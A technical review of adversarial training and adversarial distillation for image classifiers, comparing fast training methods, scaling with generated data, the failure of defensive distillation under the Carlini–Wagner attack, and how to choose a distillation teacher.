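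### Robustness and cost under equal conditions

Pan and Yao rewrote all their methods in a single codebase and ran each with three random seeds. They recorded training time and peak memory as well as accuracy. They banned both outside photographs and generated images. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs.

| Method | AutoAttack | Standard deviation | Training time |
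|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 0.08 | 2,647 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 1,941 s |
| Free-AT | 44.34% | 0.17 | 1,979 s |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| FGSM-AT | 37.28% | 0.30 | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 | 2,943 s |

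NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training. Both come within half a point of PGD-AT with weight averaging in about 40% of the training time. Comparing LIET with plain PGD-AT would be unfair because LIET also uses weight averaging. LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 55.97% to 54.17% under PGD-50 but trails it slightly under AutoAttack. Pan also helped to develop LIET and FGSM-UAP, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

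Plain FGSM training (FGSM-AT) can score 37% even if it collapses, because Pan and Yao tested each run's best checkpoint, not its last, and the running average of the weights often survives a collapse for several epochs or longer. The 37% therefore probably comes from a network early in training. Its clean accuracy of 69.17%, the lowest in the CIFAR-10 comparison, fits this explanation.

ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay linear around each image, shows why one run is not enough. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs near 47% and a third near 3%, so a single run could have made it look like either a respectable defence or a useless one. By the same calculation, the failed run would have scored about 37% under PGD-50, so even a 50-step attack would not have revealed most of the drop in robustness.

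Rankings on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to harder datasets. NuAT drops to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD-AT scores 26.90%. LIET nearly matches averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-100, with 26.64%, and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet, with 19.88% against 19.77%. Savings in time and memory can also disappear. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD-AT, and FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of memory, about four times as much as PGD-AT.

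### The latest fast methods and the cost of tuning

The method in Pan's November 2026 paper has overtaken averaged PGD-AT on two of the three datasets. It combines a single-step attack with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. As a safeguard, the program resets the weights to their running average if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Without this safeguard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

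| Dataset | Pan's method | Averaged PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.77% |

A CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD-AT and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest earlier fast methods. The lead of 0.46 points over LIET therefore comes with at least 30% more training time. The evidence that the collapse is gone is also weak because, as Pan notes, four successful runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard acted in only one of them, and when Pan set its threshold to 10 points instead of 8, that run ended at 7.94%.

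Tuning also takes compute. One of Pan's two penalties has a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, but the same weight on CIFAR-100 cut robust accuracy to 11.2%. Small searches led to weights of 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan took the rival methods' scores from Pan and Yao's benchmark and did not retrain or retune those methods, so the extra tuning could explain part of the quarter-point lead on CIFAR-100.

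Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast training method isn't really fast if it needs a search for new settings on each new dataset. They used the same settings for SORA on every dataset and the best published configuration for each competing method. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST (medical tissue images) and ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes). AAER is another method that penalises abnormal attacked images.

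| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM is stable in Pan and Yao's tests, but in Teymourian and colleagues' tests it fails almost completely on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found either none that worked on PathMNIST or only ones that did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. A fast baseline that is reliable on CIFAR-10 should therefore be checked again for collapse on any new kind of image.

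### Network size and training images

RobustBench usually mixes differences in method, network and data, but some of its entries differ mainly in one respect.

| Dataset and shared conditions | What differs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 million generated images | PreActResNet-18 / WideResNet-28-10 / WideResNet-70-16 | 58.50% / 63.38% / 66.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 / WideResNet-70-16 | 38.77% / 42.66% |
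| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | without / with outside images | 57.14% / 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16, standard / modified design | 70.69% / 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | TRADES loss / newer version of the KL loss | 67.31% / 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 50 million generated images | TRADES loss / newer version of the KL loss | 38.77% / 39.18% |

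The first three comparisons are the cleanest because each uses models from a single paper. The others compare models from different papers, which may also differ in training. Still, a larger network or more images raised robust accuracy by 3.9 to 8.7 points, far more than the roughly 0.4 points added by the newer loss. A modest mismatch in model size or data can therefore easily hide the effect of a new method, or create the appearance of one.

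Generated images come from a model trained to produce new pictures like those in a dataset. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which supplied the models in the first comparison, showed that such images could work about as well as outside photographs. Its network scored 66.10%, compared with 65.87% for the same network trained with outside images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then used a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. With 50 million generated images, half as many as the earlier paper used, it raised the score of a WideResNet-70-16 by 4.58 points, to 70.69%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 42.67%, 8.03 points above the previous best. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number here, although the two papers' training settings may also differ.

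### How far scaling goes

To find out how best to divide computation between network size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used generators of varying quality and fitted formulas to the results. One formula predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

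$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version, B and E also depend on image quality. With high-quality images, it is best to increase N and D at about the same rate.

By this measure, the previous leader, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, had too many weights for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a smaller model, a WideResNet-82-8, on more images. It has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59%, almost a point higher. Matching total computation is therefore not quite enough for a fair comparison, because a new defence can gain a point by dividing that computation better between model size and data.

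Their record model, a WideResNet-94-16, needed over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. One reason is that some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record model, and the researchers used the results to judge 727 of them invalid. Excluding those images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the panel had only three people, all from one team, but 100% is probably the wrong target at this perturbation budget.

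### The current leaders

The leading models on RobustBench in 2026 date from 2023 and 2024. Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024.

| Dataset | Leading model | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 42.66% |

MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 entry, adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and raises its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, which makes it the most robust model in Bunzel's list. A stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%, less than the score of the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, so MeanSparse is second.

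The "extra data" column can mislead because it marks outside photographs but not generated images, so both leaders are listed as using no extra data. Among entries that list neither outside nor generated images, the best scores are 58.09% on CIFAR-10 and 32.52% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. Generated images can also affect a distilled student indirectly, through teachers trained on them. Lee and Chung used several such teachers.

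On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion images. Few researchers could train a baseline of that size.

### Generated images and the test set

Pan and Yao object that very large generated datasets weaken the separation between training and test data. The generator is trained only on the training images, but a set of 300 million generated images contains 30,000 for every CIFAR-10 test image, and some may closely resemble particular test images. A model trained on them might then score higher on this test set than on new photographs of the same kind.

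*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted 6 million generated images into ten equal groups by how closely they matched the real CIFAR-10 distribution, as judged by a separate network. It then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy was up to 4 percentage points higher with the closest group than with the most distant one.

This result is consistent with the objection, but it could also have a harmless cause: the network may simply learn more from realistic images. The sorting measured how close the images were to the distribution as a whole, not to individual test images. A better test would remove the generated images nearest to test images and retrain, or test existing models on newly collected photographs. Until someone does this for the leading models, their exact scores deserve some caution. The bias is unlikely to explain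 most of the gain, because outside photographs gave almost the same improvement in 2020 and 2021.

The objection is weaker when a defence and its baseline use the same generated images, because any bias then raises both scores and much of it should cancel in the difference between them.

### Which comparisons isolate a method

To isolate the effect of a new method, researchers need to train the baseline themselves with the same network design, real and generated images, and tuning effort. They also need to run any single-step method with several seeds. Pan and Yao's results come closest to this standard, though they fix the number of epochs and let training time vary. This is fair as long as training time appears beside accuracy.

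If a new defence takes more computation to train than its baseline, a comparison at equal computation is also useful. Training PGD-AT for more epochs may not help, because of robust overfitting. A larger network or more generated images would make better use of the extra computation, but the result should appear separately from the comparison on identical networks.

Leaderboard records only show what is attainable with a given set of resources. A defence that reaches 52% with a ResNet-18 and no extra images may be an advance, even though the record is 73.71%. One that reaches 64% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 100 million generated images falls short of the 66.10% that an existing model scores with the same resources, even though it is far above a 50% baseline.

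## Training a distillation baseline

Two different defences are called distillation. Defensive distillation trains a network on clean images at a high softmax temperature, and attackers defeated it in 2016. Adversarial distillation trains a student on attacked images to match a robust teacher. This is the one to use as a baseline alongside PGD-AT and TRADES. If a results table lists only "distillation", readers should check which one was used.

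### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed the first method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They borrowed the soft labels and temperature of Hinton and colleagues but gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, because they wanted resistance to attack and had no need for a smaller model. The procedure has four steps:

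1. Train a network on the true labels with its softmax at a high temperature T, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

None of these steps involves an attacked image. The idea was to make the network's output less sensitive to its input. With $z_i$ for the raw class scores and $q_i$ for the probabilities, the sensitivity of class i to changes in the image is the gradient

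$$\nabla_x q_i = \frac{q_i}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_k q_k \nabla_x z_k\Big).$$

If the scores stay fixed, a higher temperature reduces this sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to keep the sensitivity low after step 4, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

The defence appeared to work in their experiments. They used an attack that changes a few input values per image (at most 112) by a large amount, and tried to make the model classify each of 100 test images as each of the nine other classes. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

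| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at any temperature, so the defence seemed to cost almost nothing.

### Why the gradients vanished

During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network has to learn scores about 100 times larger to fit the same labels. The scores are still large at test time, when the softmax no longer divides them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the sum of the absolute scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

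We can see the effect on an attack in a case with two classes. Let g be the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. The probability of the wrong class is $1/(1+e^{g})$, which is also the size of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to g.

- With a gap of 5, the gradient is 0.0067, which is small but usable.
- With a gap of 500, it is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

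The large gap is also 100 times more sensitive to changes in the image, but a factor of 100 makes no difference to a number that small. FGSM and PGD use the sign of each colour value's gradient to decide which way to move it, so their steps change nothing when every gradient is zero.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which score is highest for any image. The decision boundary doesn't move, and every adversarial example for the original network still works. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients that attackers rely on vanish but the adversarial examples still exist. Papernot and colleagues had themselves found that at T = 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother, more robust model.

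### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) were the first to break the defence, using an existing attack with three small changes, one of which was to shrink the inputs to the softmax. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues had allowed changes to 112 of 784 pixels, or 14%.

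Their longer paper introduced a new attack, which researchers still use. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack fixes the goal, a chosen wrong class k, and looks for the smallest change that reaches it. In its main version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq k} z_i(x') - z_k(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

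The first term measures the size of the change. The second is positive while some other class scores higher than k, and it stops falling once k leads by a margin κ, which is normally 0. Because f uses the raw scores rather than the softmax, large scores don't make its gradient vanish.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack uses binary search over 20 values of c to find the smallest that works, and runs 10,000 optimisation steps for each. To keep every colour value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and searches over w, which can be any number. Carlini and Wagner chose f after comparing seven candidates. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, which needed changes about three times as large as the best candidate did.

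Two other versions of the attack measure the change differently. One looks for the fewest altered pixels by repeatedly running the main attack and freezing the pixel that matters least. The other limits the largest change to any value by penalising every change above a threshold and lowering the threshold by 10% whenever all changes fall below it.

Against networks distilled at T = 100, all three versions succeeded on 100% of the images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L∞ change needed to reach a random wrong class from 0.013 to 0.023 (about 3/255 to 6/255), which is still below the usual budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change their attack needed. The older attack's success rate again fell quickly as the temperature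 rose.

Dividing the scores by T before the softmax restores the gradients. This made one of the older attacks work against distilled networks, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who had fixed the gradients but tried only FGSM would still have concluded that the defence worked.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the distilled network without using its gradients. They crafted adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and applied them to the distilled one, raising κ so that the undefended network misclassified the images with high confidence. Nearly every example transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20. The distilled network needed κ = 40, but every example transferred at that level. They recommend this test for any new defence because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

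Given these results, beating defensive distillation shows almost nothing about how strong a defence is. Including it as a baseline can even mislead readers, because a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss may stall on the distilled model's tiny gradients and make the model look robust.

### Passing on a teacher's robustness

A student that copies a robust teacher might acquire some of its robustness. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl et al., 2019) first tested whether clean images are enough for this. The students were MobileNetV2 networks, a small design for phones. The table shows their robust accuracy under PGD-20 after training on only clean images.

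| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT WideResNet-34-10 | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet-34-10 | 56.61% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT WideResNet | 28.36% | 1.30% |

The first student was trained at a temperature of 30, and PGD defeated it without any changes to the attack. Its teacher was an ordinary network, so the student probably learned to match scores of normal size. Defensive distillation produces inflated scores by training the teacher itself at a high temperature.

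The other rows show that distillation on clean images does not reliably transfer robustness. Of two students whose teachers were about equally robust, one kept most of that robustness and the other lost nearly all of it. Training on clean images penalizes differences from the teacher only on those images, so a student can match its teacher closely on all of them and still behave differently on nearby inputs.

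Goldblum and colleagues therefore added an attack to the training. With the same ResNet-18 teacher, their method, ARD, raised the MobileNetV2 student from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the teacher's own 44.46%. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's probabilities on the clean images.
2. Run PGD against the student with the true labels, exactly as in PGD-AT.
3. Compare the student's probabilities on the attacked images with the teacher's on the clean ones.
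4. Update the student's weights and leave the teacher's alone.

Writing t(x) and s(x) for the probabilities of the teacher and the student, both at temperature T, the loss for one image is

$$\alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, s(x)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the true label. By default α is 1, which removes the second term. ARD then differs from PGD-AT only in its target: PGD-AT trains the network towards the true class with probability 1, and ARD towards the teacher's soft label. TRADES has a similar KL term, but its target is the network's own prediction on the clean image.

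### How later methods changed the losses

Later methods changed the loss that guides the attack, the loss that trains the student, or both. The table follows the notation of Lee and Chung and leaves out temperatures and optional clean terms. The IAD row comes from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) and shows the version that builds on ARD.

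| Method | The attack maximises | Training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ |
| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, s(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x) \parallel s(x+\delta)) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(s(x) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x+\delta) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x+\delta) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ |
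| IGDM with AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x+\delta) \parallel s(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x+\delta) \parallel s(x+\delta)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\Delta_t \parallel \Delta_s)$ |

Papers differ in the order of the two arguments to the KL divergence, and the order changes the value. Goldblum et al. and Zhu et al. both put the student first. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23 in that order and 0.31 in the reverse. Some of the difference between papers may be only notation, since common software libraries take the arguments in the reverse order, so it is best to check the code.

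**IAD** (introspective adversarial distillation) responds to a weakness in ARD's teacher. A robust teacher learned to resist attacks on itself, but in distillation the attacks target the student and become harder as the student improves. Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy on these attacked images fell during training. They therefore divided the images into three groups:

- If the teacher is right on both the clean and the attacked image, the student should follow it fully.
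- If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should follow it partly and also keep its prediction close to its own clean one.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely only on its own clean prediction.

They ruled out the case where the teacher misclassifies the clean image but classifies the attacked one correctly, reasoning that an attack only makes a wrong prediction worse. That holds for the network under attack, but here the attack targets the student, not the teacher, so a few such images could exist.

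To avoid sorting images into groups, Zhu and colleagues weight the teacher's part of the loss by $t_y(x+\delta)^{\beta}$, the teacher's probability for the true class on the attacked image, raised to the power β. With β = 2, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.81, and 0.2 gives 0.04. But the version of IAD that builds on ARD leaves this weight out and adds a TRADES-like term for the student's own consistency. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes IAD as a form of ARD that takes the teacher's uncertainty into account, which doesn't fit this version. Anyone who uses IAD as a baseline should therefore give the exact formula.

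The problem that IAD addresses may also be smaller with newer teachers. Lee and Chung tested two teachers on training images perturbed to fool their students, and the teachers classified 98.7% and 99.4% of them correctly. Each teacher's accuracy stayed above 94% even on the fifth of the images about which it was least certain.

**RSLAD** (robust soft label adversarial distillation) removes the true labels and lets the teacher's soft labels guide the attack as well. In ARD, the attack and the training have different aims: the attack lowers the probability of the true class, while training tries to match the teacher's whole distribution. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. An attack could move the student's probabilities to either of these:

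| Student under attack | Cross-entropy | KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

ARD's attack selects the first, where the student already nearly agrees with the teacher and has little to learn, while RSLAD's attack selects the second, where the mismatch is much larger.

**AdaAD** (adaptive adversarial distillation) searches within the attack budget for the image on which the student and teacher disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on that image. ARD and RSLAD always use the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the target. With AdaAD, the student learns to copy the teacher throughout the allowed range, but it can also copy the teacher's mistakes. If an attack pushes both networks to the same wrong prediction, the loss there is zero, so the student isn't corrected. ARD and RSLAD would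 still train it towards the teacher's prediction on the clean image.

**IGDM** (indirect gradient distillation module) tries to match how the two networks' outputs change, as well as the outputs themselves. Comparing gradients directly would require differentiating them a second time, which is expensive. Instead, IGDM compares the raw scores z at two points on opposite sides of the clean image:

$$\Delta = z(x+\delta) - z(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\nabla z(x)\cdot\delta.$$

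The approximation is good if the network is nearly linear around the image, as adversarially trained networks tend to be. $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_s$ are these differences for the teacher and the student. They can be negative, so they need a softmax before they can be compared with a KL divergence. Lee and Chung also give a version with $z(x+\delta) - z(x)$. The symmetric version should be more accurate, because the effects of curvature on the two sides cancel.

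IGDM is added to other methods, and Lee and Chung combine it with AdaAD because this gave the best results. IGDM's weight λ depends heavily on the dataset. They use 1 for CIFAR-10, 10 for Tiny-ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-100.

### Two teachers, or a copy of the student

Robust teachers are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks, and their students inherit this weakness. Some methods therefore use two teachers. In MTARD (2022), an ordinary teacher guides the student on clean images and a robust one guides it on attacked images. CIARD (2025) also keeps retraining the robust teacher during distillation, because the attacks change as the student trains. Both methods have to balance the two teachers, which adds settings to tune.

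Self-distillation needs no large teacher because it uses an earlier robust network with the same architecture as the student. Unlike defensive distillation, it trains on adversarial examples. In a second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced robust overfitting in the student, while one saved at the end of training made it worse.

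### Teacher mode and temperature

The teacher should run in eval mode throughout. In train mode, its soft label for one image would depend on the other images in the batch, and its stored batch normalisation averages would drift even with its weights frozen. AdaAD would be affected most because it passes attacked images through the teacher at every attack step. A simple check is to measure the teacher's test accuracy before and after distillation, since any difference means the teacher has changed. The teacher and student should also receive the same random crop and flip of each image, or the soft label will be for a slightly different image from the one the student receives.

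The temperature T matters less than its history suggests. When the student and teacher use the same T, the KL loss is zero if the differences between the student's class scores match the teacher's, whatever the value of T. A higher T gives more weight to mismatches among unlikely classes, but it doesn't require larger scores.

By contrast, a term with the true labels at a temperature of T favours scores that are T times larger, which is how defensive distillation came to hide its gradients. Goldblum and colleagues apply the temperature to this term too, though this has no effect at their default of α = 1. Zhu and colleagues keep the term at a temperature of 1, which is safer. Lee and Chung's formulas have no temperature, which amounts to T = 1 everywhere and is the simplest choice for a baseline.

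### The weight of the clean term

Most of these methods allow an extra loss term that trains the student on clean images. This term is the cross-entropy with the true label for ARD, and a KL divergence from the teacher's prediction for RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. According to Lee and Chung, the papers that introduced those last three methods set the term's weight to zero in practice, because the drop in robustness outweighed the gain in clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues found that giving the clean term some weight helps on harder datasets.

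Lee and Chung varied the weight for their own method, SAAD, which applies the clean term mainly to images on which the teacher stays confident under attack. The student was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight of the clean term | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| 0.1 | 85.49% | 50.14% |
| 0.2 | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| 0.25 | 87.93% | 47.02% |
| 0.3 | 88.13% | 42.65% |
| 0.5 | 88.19% | 40.78% |

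Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 adds 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lowers robustness by 0.6 points. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds another 1.7 points of clean accuracy but lowers robustness by another 7.1. The weight at which robustness starts to fall sharply will differ for other methods and teachers, and Lee and Chung found a worse trade-off when they applied the term equally to all images. A weight of zero is therefore the safe default. Anyone who wants more clean accuracy should try several small values and measure clean and robust accuracy on held-out images.

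### What each method costs and gains

ARD needs little more compute than PGD-AT because its attack involves only the student, and the teacher makes a single forward pass per batch. AdaAD and IGDM need far more compute because each attack step also requires a forward and backward pass through the teacher. The largest teacher that Lee and Chung used, a WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million weights, about 33 times as many as a ResNet-18 student.

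They measured speed and memory on one graphics card, and separately distilled 15 robust teachers into a ResNet-18 with each method. The table shows the speeds converted into hours for their 200-epoch schedule, and the students' CIFAR-10 scores averaged over the 15 teachers.

| Method | Average AutoAttack | Time for 200 epochs | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 45.2% | 11 hours | 4.7 GB |
| IAD | 45.2% | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
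| RSLAD | 47.6% | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
| AdaAD | 49.1% | 163 hours | 26.8 GB |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 49.6% | 171 hours | 26.8 GB |

The ranking hardly depends on the teacher. RSLAD beat ARD with all 15 teachers, and AdaAD beat RSLAD with all 15. Adding IGDM to AdaAD helped with 14 and made no difference with the other. IAD beat ARD with only five, so its extra term did not help in these tests. Lee is also the first author of the paper that introduced IGDM, so it would be useful for another group to replicate IGDM's small lead.

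Some of the time differences probably come from the code. RSLAD took about 60% longer per epoch than ARD, although its loss, like ARD's, needs the teacher's prediction only for the clean image, which a program can compute once and reuse in every attack step.

Lee and Chung avoid most of AdaAD's extra computation. They compute the teacher's scores on the clean image once, together with the gradient of the score for the true class. At each attack step, they estimate how δ changes that score by multiplying the gradient by δ, and leave the other scores unchanged. The attack then needs only one backward pass through the teacher instead of ten. With this shortcut, their own method trained at 4.8 epochs per hour, compared with 1.2 for AdaAD, though it still needed 26.3 GB of memory.

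RSLAD is a sensible minimum for a new defence with a small student, because it gains 2.4 points over ARD for seven more hours of training. AdaAD adds another 1.5 points but takes almost nine times as long as RSLAD. The extra time is worthwhile if the new defence also uses a large teacher during its attack, or if the researchers claim to have the most robust distilled student. If they have to train the teacher themselves, that training time counts too, although they can use one teacher for many students.

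## Choosing the teacher for distillation

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung used RSLAD to distil the leading RobustBench model, which scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the student scored 44.07%. With a teacher that scored only 56.94%, the student scored 52.21%. The 8.1-point difference between the students is nearly twice the average gap between ARD and IGDM, so choosing the teacher at the top of the leaderboard may produce a weak baseline.

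### The capacity-gap explanation

In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, the paper that introduced RSLAD, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) distilled six teachers into a ResNet-18. The teachers ranged in size from another ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The student's robustness rose with the size of the teacher up to a WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights as the student, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that beyond some size the teacher is too complex for the student to learn from. They therefore recommended a moderately large teacher.

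Their experiment can't separate the effect of a teacher's size from the effect of its training, though. They trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES but took the two largest from another group. Student robustness started to fall at the switch to the other group's teachers.

Some of Lee and Chung's 15 teachers are the same size but come from different papers. The table lists each teacher by the first author of its paper, with the AutoAttack accuracy of the teacher and its RSLAD student.

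| Teacher | Network | Weights | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Cui | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% |
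| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% |

The three WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same capacity, but their students differ by up to 8.5 points. The Sehwag teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, yet the student ended up ten points less robust than the teacher. The Rebuffi teacher is 24 times as large and produced a much better student. Across all 15 teachers, the student's score has a correlation of only 0.11 with the teacher's size and −0.22 with the teacher's robust accuracy.

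### Whether attacks on the student also move the teacher

Lee and Chung proposed a different explanation, based on how the teacher responds to attacks crafted on the student. Let $\delta_S$ be a perturbation crafted on the student and $\delta_T$ one crafted on the teacher, with t(x) again for the teacher's probabilities. An image counts as transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

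An image is transferable if the student's attack leaves the teacher's prediction closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its clean prediction. Suppose a teacher gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 on a clean image, and 0.5 and 0.5 under its own attack. If the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31 from the clean prediction and 0.02 from the prediction under the teacher's own attack, so the image is transferable. If the student's attack moves it only to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.33, so the image is not transferable. This measure differs from the success rate of a transfer attack because the teacher can still choose the right class in both cases.

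With the Chen teacher, 98.1% of the training images were transferable, compared with 19.9% for Bartoldson and 14.9% for Gowal. Across the 15 teachers, this share correlates at 0.90 with the RSLAD student's AutoAttack accuracy. The two teachers with the highest shares come from the same paper by Chen, but the correlation is still 0.90 without them.

This doesn't show that transferability is the cause. In their second paper, Lee and Chung call the shortage of transferable images a symptom. The share of such images depends on the student as well as the teacher, and Lee and Chung's method raised it from 19.9% to 32.6% without changing the teacher. Attacks made against an overfitted student may work on no other model. The measure also helps little in choosing a teacher in advance, because computing it requires a trained student.

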